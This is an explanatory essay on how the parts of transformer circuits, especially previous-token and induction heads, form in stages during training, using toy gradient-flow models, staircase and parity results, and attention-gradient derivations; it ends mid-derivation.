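# The order in which the parts of a neural network circuit form during training

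## What does it mean for a circuit to form in stages?

A circuit is a set of components in a neural network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In most research on circuits, researchers start with a trained network, pick a behaviour, find the components responsible for it and work out what each one contributes. How those components formed is a separate question. The network's parameters start as random numbers and training adjusts all of them gradually, so the components of a circuit need not form at the same time, and one that forms early may serve a different function until the others exist.

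According to one account, such circuits form in stages. An early part grows because it is useful on its own. A later part then begins to use it, and that use changes the early part. To state this account precisely enough to test it, we need some background on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### Transformers and their training

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. The training loss measures how far those predictions missed. In the notation of *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), the loss at position $i$ is

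$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{\le i}),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The total loss averages this over positions. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient is local, meaning that it measures only the effect of small changes to the network in its current state. If a component would be useful only once some other component existed, the gradient does not favor forming it before then.

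Inside the model, each position carries a vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

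where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far. A component "reads" the stream by multiplying it with a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding its own output. One component is upstream of another if the other can read its output; the other is then downstream. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single attention head works in a small part of them, so two heads can write to the same stream without disturbing each other. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who worked out much of this description, add that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

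The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer transforms the stream at one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head has four weight matrices. From the stream at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one:

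$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

An attention route is a path by which an attention head carries information from one position to another. The head's queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and its values and output matrix determine what information arrives.

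Research on training often uses checkpoints and ablation. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training, and public model families such as Pythia come with long series of them. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see how much the model depends on that component.

### The induction circuit

The standard example of a circuit with parts in two layers is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. If the text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again later, the circuit raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that this ability appears suddenly, early in training. The paper defines an induction head by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, a demanding test because knowing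 which words usually follow which doesn't help.

A text might contain an unfamiliar name, "Zorvath", that the model receives as two tokens, "Zor" (A) and "vath" (B). The name occurs once, other text follows, and then "Zor" occurs again.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. The stream at B now holds both the identity of B, from the embedding, and a vector that encodes "preceded by A". In the second layer, an induction head at the second A computes a query from the current token, A. The key at B's position comes from the part of the stream that encodes "preceded by A", so it matches the query and the head attends to B. The value comes from the part that encodes B's identity, and the head writes that identity to the stream at the second A. The final layer turns the stream into probabilities,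 and the probability of "vath" is now higher.

The algebra is short. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings, $P = W_O W_V$ the copying matrix of the previous-token head, and $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ the matching matrix of the induction head. Leaving out scaling and all other components, the stream at B after the first layer is $e_B + P e_A$, and the attention score from the second A to B is

$$e_A^\top M (e_B + P e_A) = e_A^\top M e_B + e_A^\top M P\, e_A .$$

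If the product $MP$ gives a high score when the same token is on both sides and a low score otherwise, the second term lets the head find the right place for any A, including tokens it has never seen paired with B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the upstream head changes the downstream head's keys. They measure it by the size of $MP$ relative to the sizes of $M$ and $P$.

One layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A share no information at the outset, so a query for A has nothing to match at B's position. The model trained in that study has two attention layers, with one head in each and no MLPs, which is about the smallest form the circuit can take. Circuits in larger models are less tidy. In the language model that *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines, the circuit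 has two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token, a type of head the idealised version lacks.

### Why would training build either head?

The induction head needs the previous-token head to record at B's position that the preceding token was A, because otherwise it has nothing to match. If the induction head is missing, that information is still present at B's position, but no computation at the second A uses it.

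Ablation shows the first half of this dependence, with some noise. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion active parameters, then measuring how often the model's top guess was right on synthetic repetitions. The clearest result was in Pythia, where accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%, so much of the damage was not specific to previous-token heads. OLMo's fall to zero is weak evidence because its accuracy started at only 1.00% and rose to 2.20% when random heads were removed.

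So each head seems useless without the other, and gradient descent cannot plan ahead. What makes it build either?

A crude model lays out the possible answers. Let $u$ be the vector that the upstream part writes and $d$ the strength with which the downstream part reads it. While both are small, the reduction in loss is roughly

$$a \cdot u \;+\; b\,d \;+\; d\,(c \cdot u).$$

Here $a$ represents what $u$ contributes without the downstream part $d$, $b$ represents what $d$ contributes without $u$, and $c$ is the direction in which $u| must point for the two to work together. Gradient descent moves $u$ along $a + d\,c$ and changes $d$ at the rate $b + c \cdot u$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, each part grows only in proportion to the other, so neither moves much when both start near zero. This is one source of plateaus, stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. Accounts of circuit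 formation differ in their assumptions about $a$ and $b$.

Under the staged account, $a$ is substantial and $b$ is small. The account consists of three claims, and any of them could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. *The upstream part lowers the loss by itself.* A previous-token head gives the model the last two tokens to predict from instead of one, and "York" has likelier successors if the model also has access to the "New" before it.
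2. *A downstream route then forms to read it.* As $u$ grows, so does $c \cdot u$, and with it the push on the downstream part. This requires some overlap between $a$ and $c$. If what the upstream part writes for its own use has nothing in common with what the downstream part could use, the early growth does not help.
3. *Gradient through that route reshapes the upstream part.* Once $d$ is no longer small, the update to $u$ contains $d\,c$ as well as $a$, and $u$ turns towards the direction that serves the downstream part.

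The reshaping claim depends on where training signals come from. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* points out that the vector at each position has two roles: it feeds the prediction of the next token, and it supplies keys and values to every later position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) accordingly splits the gradient for a representation at one position into three parts that add up to the whole. The direct gradient comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached gradient comes from predictions at later positions, back through attention. The shared gradient is the remainder, which changes the representation only because the same weights are used elsewhere. In the crude model, $a$ is the direct gradient on what the previous-token head writes at B, and $d\,c$ is the pre-cached gradient that arrives from the second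 A.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an early example of a circuit that seems to form in stages. In a deep transformer trained on a synthetic retrieval task, an induction circuit using layers 14 and 21 appeared abruptly after 450 epochs (passes through the training data) of slow learning. A head in layer 22 followed soon after, and then heads in layers 23 and 24, which reused the earlier ones to retrieve tokens further along the chain. However, the first induction circuit formed in one abrupt step even though it spans two layers, and we cannot tell from the order in which the heads appeared whether the later ones changed the earlier ones.

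In the first rival account, the downstream part forms first because $b$ is the larger term. An induction head both matches and copies, and copying alone lowers the loss because a token that has already occurred in a text is more likely than average to occur again. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models, which cannot form the induction circuit, devote much of their capacity to heads that copy in this cruder way. A second-layer head could start like that and acquire its matching later. The gradient that creates the previous-token head would then come through this second-layer head, which can match only by using the previous-token head's output.

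On the other rival account, $a$ and $b$ are both negligible and the parts grow together, each strengthening the signal to the other. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a two-layer model in which no head showed a previous-token or induction pattern at training step 120. By step 200, as the loss dropped, first-layer heads had become previous-token heads and second-layer heads had become induction heads. The paper calls the emergence simultaneous, but a comparison of two moments 80 steps apart would miss a short lead by either side. The task also involves little besides matching and copying, so a previous-token head has few other ways to be useful, which may well push $a$ towards zero.

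Steps in a loss curve do not show which of these accounts applies. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) finds clear stages in a model with a single attention layer, where no head receives another's output. All heads first learn to attend to the same most informative positions, and only later specialize. The model therefore learns in stages without building one part on another. The paper notes that even in simple settings, it remains unclear how individual heads coordinate.

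### Three senses of "first"

Disputes about the order in which a circuit's parts form also depend on what counts as a part being present. Studies use at least three standards, which can give different answers for the same training run.

Researchers most commonly count part of a circuit as formed when they can detect its pattern. They run each checkpoint on test sequences and measure how strongly a head attends to the previous token, or to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates a head's formation to the first checkpoint at which a selectivity ratio passes 50 for induction heads or 100 for previous-token heads. Some threshold is unavoidable, but using different thresholds for different kinds of head may produce a small gap in the dates. For information without a visible attention pattern, researchers train a probe, a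 small classifier that tries to recover some property from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the model uses it, because the stream can contain information that no later layer reads.

Ablation gives a stricter standard, by which a part exists once removing it does damage. Predicting repeated random tokens requires both a previous-token head and an induction head, so removing either one does little damage until the other exists. Ablation scored on this task will therefore tend to show the two heads forming at the same time, even if one formed first. Ablation scored on ordinary text can detect a previous-token head that helps with next-token prediction long before any induction head uses its output. Ablation can also miss a part that is in use if a redundant pathway takes over when the part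 is removed.

The last standard is that a part has reached its final form, which researchers measure by its similarity to the same part at the last checkpoint. A part can be detectable while still far from its final form. Barez and colleagues describe features whose meaning is already settled while their directions in the stream continue to drift. The set of heads that act as induction heads can also change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, of all the heads that were induction heads either at formation or in the finished model, only about a third were induction heads at both points.

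Researchers measure even the same circuit in different ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* cites one earlier study that tracked the induction circuit using its attention scores and the model's gain from longer context, and another that used K-composition, a property of the weights.

Here is an invented training run in which the three standards give three different orders.

| Standard | Previous-token head | Induction head | First |
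|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern passes its threshold | step 1,000 | step 2,000 | previous-token head |
| Ablation lowers accuracy on repeated random tokens | step 2,000 | step 2,000 | neither |
| Output stays at least 95% similar to the last checkpoint | step 9,000 | step 5,000 | induction head |

The results in the table are consistent with each other. At step 1,000 the previous-token head attends to the previous token because that helps with ordinary text. Accuracy on random repetitions is still zero, so ablating the head cannot lower it. At step 2,000 the induction head starts to match, and removing either head now breaks the behaviour. The induction head settles by step 5,000. Meanwhile, other heads have begun to read the previous-token head's output, and the gradient through them keeps changing that output until step 9,000, in dimensions that the induction head does not read. If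 the test used ordinary text, ablation would no longer date both heads to the same step, because ablating the previous-token head would raise the loss from step 1,000 onwards, 1,000 steps before the induction head started to match.

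## Why would a part be learned before the part that uses it?

When two parts are useful only together, each slows the other's learning while both are weak. A model with two parameters is enough to calculate how long this delays training, and how much shorter the delay is if one part is also useful on its own.

### The cost of needing a partner

Let $a$ and $b$ stand for the strengths of the upstream part and the downstream part. (In the crude model above, the same letters stood for coefficients.) Suppose that only their product matters and that the ideal product is 1:

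$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-ab)^2 .$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes each parameter at a rate equal to the downhill slope of the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

If both start at 0.01, they stay equal by symmetry, and the product $p = ab$ follows the logistic equation $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)$, which makes $p/(1-p)$ grow as $e^{2t}$. That ratio starts at 1/9,999 and equals 1 when the product is one half, so the product gets there at $t = \tfrac12 \ln 9{,}999 \approx 4.6$. At $t = 3$, about two thirds of that time, the loss has fallen by less than 8%. The only cause of this plateau is that each part grows slowly while the other is small.

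If we hold $a$ at 1 and train only $b$, then $b$ grows at a rate of $1-b$, which is largest at the start, and the product reaches one half at $t = \ln 1.98 \approx 0.7$ with no plateau. If $a$ starts at 1 but can still change, the product reaches one half at $t \approx 0.6$. Experimenters can do the same thing to a real circuit by clamping, which means holding a chosen internal computation at a fixed value throughout training while the rest learns.

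A third factor makes the wait much longer. With $L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ and all three parameters starting at 0.01, each follows $da/dt = a^2(1-a^3)$. While $a$ is small, this is nearly $da/dt = a^2$, whose solution $1/(1/a_0 - t)$ barely moves for most of 100 time units and then rises sharply. The product $abc$ reaches one half at about $t = 99$. If one factor is held at 1, the other two behave as in the two-factor problem, and the wait is 4.6. The starting values also matter far more with three factors. Starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the wait to 6.9 with two factors and to about 999 with three.

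Finally, return to two factors and give $a$ a use of its own:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-ab)^2 + \tfrac12\,(1-a)^2 .$$

The rate of change of $a$ becomes $b(1-ab) + (1-a)$, while the equation for $b$ does not change. When $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.01, numerical integration shows $a$, $b$ and their product passing one half at times of about 0.6, 1.3 and 1.4, respectively.

| What the loss rewards | Start | Time for the product to reach ½ |
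|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | both at 0.01 | 4.6 |
| $ab$ | $a$ held at 1, $b$ at 0.01 | 0.7 |
| $abc$ | all at 0.01 | 99 |
| $abc$ | $c$ held at 1, others at 0.01 | 4.6 |
| $ab$, and $a$ alone | both at 0.01 | 1.4 |

The last row is a small example of the staged account. At the start, 99% of the push on $a$ comes from its own term, and $b$ hardly changes because its rate of change is proportional to $a$, which is still small. As $a$ grows, so does the push on $b$. By the time the product reaches one half, nearly three quarters of the push on $a$ comes through $b$. This carries $a$ past the value it would have reached from its own term alone, to a peak of about 1.07, before it settles back to 1. In the terms of the previous section, the direct gradient first builds the upstream part, and the pre-cached gradient then becomes the larger of the two.

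This model leaves out direction and asymmetry, two features of the real problem. Because $a$ is a single number, any growth in $a$ due to the extra term also helps $b$, which isn't guaranteed for vectors. The model is also symmetric. If the extra term is $\tfrac12(1-b)^2$ instead, $b$ rises first and the total time is still 1.4. The algebra therefore doesn't explain why the upstream part in particular would be learned first. Whichever part is useful alone is learned first, and which part that is depends on the architecture and the data.

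### Where early usefulness comes from in a transformer

The residual stream gives every component a direct path to the output. Leaving out normalisation, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities at position $i$ are

$$z_i = W_U\,(e_i + o_{1,i} + o_{2,i} + \dots + o_{n,i}),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding, the $o$'s are the outputs of the components and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into one score per token. The downhill push on any one of these outputs is

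$$W_U^\top (y_i - p_i) \;+\; \text{terms that pass through later components},$$

where $p_i$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y_i$ has a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 elsewhere. The term written out contains no weights from other layers. It is the same vector for the first layer as for the last, and it is there from the first step of training. In a deep network without a residual stream, layer 1 can affect the output only through the weights of every later layer, which is the many-factor problem from the table. Adding outputs instead of chaining them removes much of that wait.

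A direct path is useful only if the component can improve predictions through it, and text has many simple regularities to learn. The embedding and $W_U$ can store bigram statistics, such as the high probability of "Francisco" after "San", without any attention. A previous-token head lets the model predict from the last two tokens instead of one. Small language models seem to pass through stages like these. The copying half of an induction head also has a simple use of this kind, but the matching half does not, so we can't infer from the direct path alone which of the two heads should form first.

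A part can also be learned because it is useful at other positions, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Training builds the previous-token head because it helps predict the next token at positions like the "York" in "New York". The head also runs at the "vath" in "Zorvath", where it hardly helps the prediction, and writes "preceded by Zor" there. This is the information an induction head needs, produced as a by-product of learning at other positions. The shared gradient is the part of the training signal that shapes the representation at "vath" in this way, through weights learned for their use elsewhere.

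The parts of a single head still depend on each other. If the value and output matrices contribute nothing, where the head attends has no effect, so the gradient on its queries and keys is zero. The query and key matrices also depend on each other, because the attention score uses their product. But random starting weights spread attention almost evenly over the earlier positions, and even an average over earlier tokens carries some information about the next token. The value and output matrices should therefore become useful before the head learns where to attend, which again reduces the number of factors that must be learned together.

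### Learning by stepping stones

Theorists have a cleaner version of this idea, in which they can prove how much an intermediate step is worth. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied two-layer networks whose input is a list of $d$ random numbers, each +1 or −1. The target depends on only a few of them, and the network has to find out which. Compare two targets:

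$$f_1 = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

$f_2$ is much easier to learn than $f_1$, although it looks more complicated and both depend on the same three inputs. In $f_1$, even knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the product, which is still +1 half of the time. The network therefore gets almost no signal about which inputs matter until it has started to use all three. In $f_2$, the term $x_1$ correlates with the target by itself, so some hidden neurons soon respond to $x_1$. The remaining error then rises with $x_2$ when $x_1$ is +1 and falls with $x_2$ when $x_1$ is −1. Neurons that respond to $x_1$ respond differently in these two cases, so training pushes their weight on $x_2$ in a consistent direction, and later does the same for $x_3$.

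Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn $f_2$ but not $f_1$. A method that only fits weights on fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ samples for either function, so $f_2$ takes fewer samples than $f_1$ only when the network changes its features as it learns.

Their general condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ fails, even though it contains the short staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2$, because $x_3x_4$ adds two new inputs at once. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ passes because its first four terms introduce the inputs one at a time. Every function that the networks can learn this efficiently meets the condition. The converse holds for almost all choices of coefficients, but some symmetric functions are exceptions.

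Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as the largest number of new inputs that the network must find at once when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. They conjecture that a function of $d$ inputs with leap $k$ takes about $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$ training steps, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, $f_2$ would take 100 steps and $f_1$ would take 10,000. A product of six inputs has leap 6 and would take about $100^5$, or ten billion, steps. If the target also includes the product of the first three of those inputs as a separate term, the leap falls to 3 and the time to about 10,000 steps.

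They also trained a network on a staircase function with uneven steps, whose terms were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of its 100 inputs. The test error fell in four drops with plateaus between them, and the longest plateau came before the largest leap, from 9 inputs to 14. The proofs apply only to a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and to two-layer networks whose layers are trained one at a time with modified gradient steps. They establish the sequence of plateaus only when the leaps grow as training goes on.

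This supports one premise of the staged account, that a feature that is useful on its own can make the next feature far easier to learn, provided the training target rewards the intermediate term. But these networks have a single hidden layer. The network first becomes sensitive to certain inputs, and later learning extends that sensitivity in the same layer, so no downstream component uses the output of an upstream one, as it would in a circuit.

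### Composite tasks in trained networks

Experiments on parity tasks come a little closer. The parity of a group of bits is whether it contains an odd number of ones. If 0 and 1 are replaced with +1 and −1, parity is the same function as the products above. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave small networks 64 random bits, with four separate groups of four hidden among them, and four control bits that indicate which groups to use. With one control bit on, the answer is the parity of the corresponding group. With all four on, it is the parity of all 16 bits in the groups.

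When the training data contained the four simple tasks and the composite task in equal amounts, networks learned the simple tasks first, and 27 of 40 then learned the composite task within two billion samples. Most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion samples.

A natural explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four group parities and the second combines them. Depth did help, since only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task, compared with 27 of 40 deeper ones, and they took much longer. But the shallower networks also did far better when the data included the simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues note in a footnote that part of the benefit therefore can't come from later layers composing the features of earlier ones. It could come from something like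 the staircase effect, in which the simple tasks reveal which bits matter. They also call the task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that real data produces effects this strong.

Both of these results vary what is in the training data, but a task that comes later may just be harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, ran a neat control for that. They trained a small two-layer network on three parities of 32 input bits, all equally frequent:

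$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_3 \oplus x_4, \qquad y_3 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4 ,$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives the parity of its inputs. Progress on $y_3$ began just after the network had mastered $y_1$ and $y_2$. This could mean that the network built $y_3$ out of the other two. It could also mean that a parity of four bits is harder than a parity of two and would have come later anyway. So they replaced $y_3$ with the parity of $x_5$ to $x_8$, which has the same difficulty and the same frequency but shares no bits with the other tasks. The network took much longer to learn it. Learning $y_1$ and $y_2$ had therefore sped up $y_3$.

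I would trust that conclusion more than anything inferred from the original learning curves, but it doesn't establish what the network reused. On the replacement task, the network could use neither the computed values of $y_1$ and $y_2$ nor the knowledge that $x_1$ to $x_4$ were the bits to look at. Liu and colleagues say only that the network must have used the earlier tasks in some implicit way.

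How two parts combine determines whether one is useful before the other exists. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 32 tasks. Each task used NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, to combine its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. On one task they highlight, the loss dropped, levelled off near half a bit, and dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

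The arithmetic explains the pause. Without either ingredient, the network can do no better than predict a 1 with probability three quarters, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits. Once it learns one ingredient, the loss is zero when that ingredient is 0, because the answer must be 1. When the ingredient is 1, the answer depends entirely on the missing ingredient and the loss is a full bit. The average is half a bit, so learning one ingredient lowers the loss even before the network learns the other. Had the tasks used XOR instead of NAND, learning only one ingredient would have left the loss unchanged at one bit. The first and last rows of the table above show this difference. For a previous-token head, predicting repeated random tokens is close to the XOR case, and predicting ordinary text is closer to the NAND case.

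### Order without any dependence

All the examples so far involve tasks that share something. But parts can also appear one after another when they have nothing to do with each other. Put two copies of the two-factor model into one loss, and give the second copy a tenth of the weight:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-ab)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac12\,(1-cd)^2 .$$

Starting from 0.01, the product $ab$ reaches one half at time 4.6 and $cd$ at time 46. $cd$ would reach one half at the same time even if $ab$ were missing. Yet the loss curve shows a plateau, a drop, a long second plateau and another drop, as it might if $cd$ needed $ab$.

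The weight in this example plays the role of frequency, which varies enormously in real text. This matters particularly for the induction circuit, because knowing the previous token helps at least a little at nearly every position, while an induction head helps only where the text repeats itself. If both heads were equally hard to learn, frequency would favour learning the previous-token head first, even if induction heads didn't need it.

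With some optimizers, unrelated skills look even more as if one depends on the other. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common task. They call this the Domino effect because finishing one skill seems to set off the learning of the next.

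The proposed cause is competition inside the optimizer. The effect is clearest in SignGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Until the common task is learned, its larger gradient determines nearly all the signs, so the rare task has little effect on the updates. Once the common task is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare task determines the signs. Plain gradient descent adds the two gradients, so neither task blocks the other, and the delay grows in proportion to how rare the rare task is. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, falls between the two.

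Their equations make this precise. Let $u_i$ be the share of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, and $p_i$ its frequency. In what they call the Resource model,

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0},$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ stands for effort lost to noise. The fraction is skill $i$'s share of the total gradient, so skills compete for a fixed amount of progress. Take two skills with frequencies 1 and 0.1, and set $N_0$ to zero. When the common skill is 90% complete, the rare one is only 21% complete. It reaches 90% itself after just 1.7 times as long.

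The Domino model is the extreme case, with no lost effort and each skill far more frequent than the next. Each skill then starts when the previous one ends, and each takes the same time $t_0$. The derivation does not include dependence between skills. To represent it, Liu and colleagues have to add to the later skill's equation a factor that stays near zero until that skill's prerequisites are learned. The two versions can give similar curves, so they needed the swapped parity task to tell them apart.

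They also give an example with four quadratic losses, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. SignGD lowers all four at the same pace if each loss depends on its own parameter, but one after another if each depends on a mixture of the four parameters.

### Plateaus between saddles

Frequency is one of several sources of this kind of order, and saddle points are another. The point $a = b = 0$ in the two-factor model is a saddle. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if both parameters grow together. Training that starts nearby moves slowly at first, then leaves the area. Larger networks have many saddles, and training can pass close to one after another, with a plateau in the loss at each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

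Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where the saddles come from. A wider network can reproduce the best solution that a network with one hidden unit can reach, for example by leaving its other units silent, and the gradient there is still zero. So the solutions of small networks are also stationary points of larger ones. Under suitable conditions, training moves from near one of these points to near the next, each time bringing in one or a few more effective units (heads, in an attention layer).

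They find two reasons why the units aren't all learned at the same time, and neither is that one unit depends on another. In two-layer linear networks, the reason is that the directions of the input-output relation differ in strength in the data, and each grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. If one direction is twice as strong as the next and both start at 0.01, the weaker one has reached only about 0.1 when the stronger reaches 1. If all the strengths are equal, the network learns every direction at the same time, after a single initial plateau.

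In linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, differences in the random starting weights are enough to make heads form one after another, even though the heads are in the same layer and neither uses the other's output. Each head's contribution is a product of its value, key and query weights, so its early growth resembles the three-factor model, where $da/dt = a^2$. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.0099. Equal strengths in the data shorten the plateaus between heads but don't remove them. Having more heads also shortens the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values are closer together.

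There is little theory for circuits that span several layers. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks. In their simulations, deeper networks also move from saddle to saddle, but they leave open which layer brings in new units at each step, which is more or less our question here. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) likewise describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as "an open problem".

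The start of training is better understood. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study how gradient descent leaves the saddle point where all weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, so deeper layers tend to be dominated by a single direction. By layer 16 the factor is at least 2. This result covers only the escape from the first saddle and doesn't show whether a later layer needed an earlier one in order to learn.

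### When frequency reverses the order

Frequency and dependence usually act together, and Minniti and colleagues combine them in one formula. They treat training as the acquisition of separate computations, and estimate the time to acquire computation $q$ as

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}.$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of training examples that need $q$, and $\kappa_q$ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network can already do. For example, $x^8$ is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that has learned to square a number and can do so three times in a row. Learning to square lowers $\kappa_q$ for $x^8$ without changing $p_q$. In a control experiment with 64 unrelated parity tasks of equal difficulty, frequency alone predicted most of the learning order, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when the network learned it.

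They then built pairs of tasks in which the output of a parent task is an ingredient of its child, and varied only how often each task appeared in the training data. Networks learned the parents first when the child appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, but learned most of the children first when the child appeared five times as often. A network that learns the child first can't be reusing a finished parent, and the loss curves fitted a model in which the network learns the child directly.

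The result at a ratio of 1.1 is the bigger obstacle to inferring a mechanism from the learning order. Minniti and colleagues reconstructed the loss in two ways, one counting a child as learned only if the network has also learned its parent, and the other counting it regardless of the parent. When the parents are learned first, the two reconstructions coincide, so the learning order and the loss curve look the same whether or not the child uses its parent.

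## How does a later attention head change what earlier layers learn?

The gradient can show whether one thing a network learns uses another, which can't be determined from the order in which it learns them. Once an attention head reads from an earlier position, the loss at the head's position depends on what upstream layers wrote at the earlier one, so gradient descent adjusts those layers to reduce that loss. In the staged account, this is how the later part changes the earlier one. The size and direction of the gradient follow from the formula for attention.

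### The gradient at the position a head reads

Call the position where the head computes its output the reader, $i$, and a position it attends to a source, $j$. Write $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention weight ($A_{ij}$ above) and

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

for the weighted average of the values, before the head applies its output matrix. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, so that the loss falls when $o_i$ moves against $g_i$.

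A source affects the reader through its value and through its key. The value enters the average with weight $\alpha_{ij}$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i .$$

Each position that attends to the source contributes its own error signal, scaled by its attention weight on the source. Training moves the source's value vector in the direction that reduces their combined error, and if the error signals point in opposite directions, they partly cancel.

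The key affects only where the head attends. Raising the score between reader and source raises $\alpha_{ij}$ and lowers all the other weights, which moves the output by $\alpha_{ij}(v_j - o_i)$ per unit of score. Since the score is $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the head's dimension,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\big[\,g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)\,\big]\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

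The bracket compares the source's value with the average the head already outputs. If the bracket is negative, more attention to this source would lower the loss, so gradient descent moves the source's key towards the reader's query. If it is positive, gradient descent moves the key away from the query. A source whose value is no better or worse than the average gets no gradient through its key, however large the reader's error is.

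Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive both formulas and call the negative of the bracketed term the advantage of a source. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same form and points out that it matches a policy gradient in reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it does better than the average action.

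Since the head computes keys and values from the residual stream, the stream at the source receives

$$W_V^\top \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i \;+\; W_K^\top \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\big[\,g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)\,\big]\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

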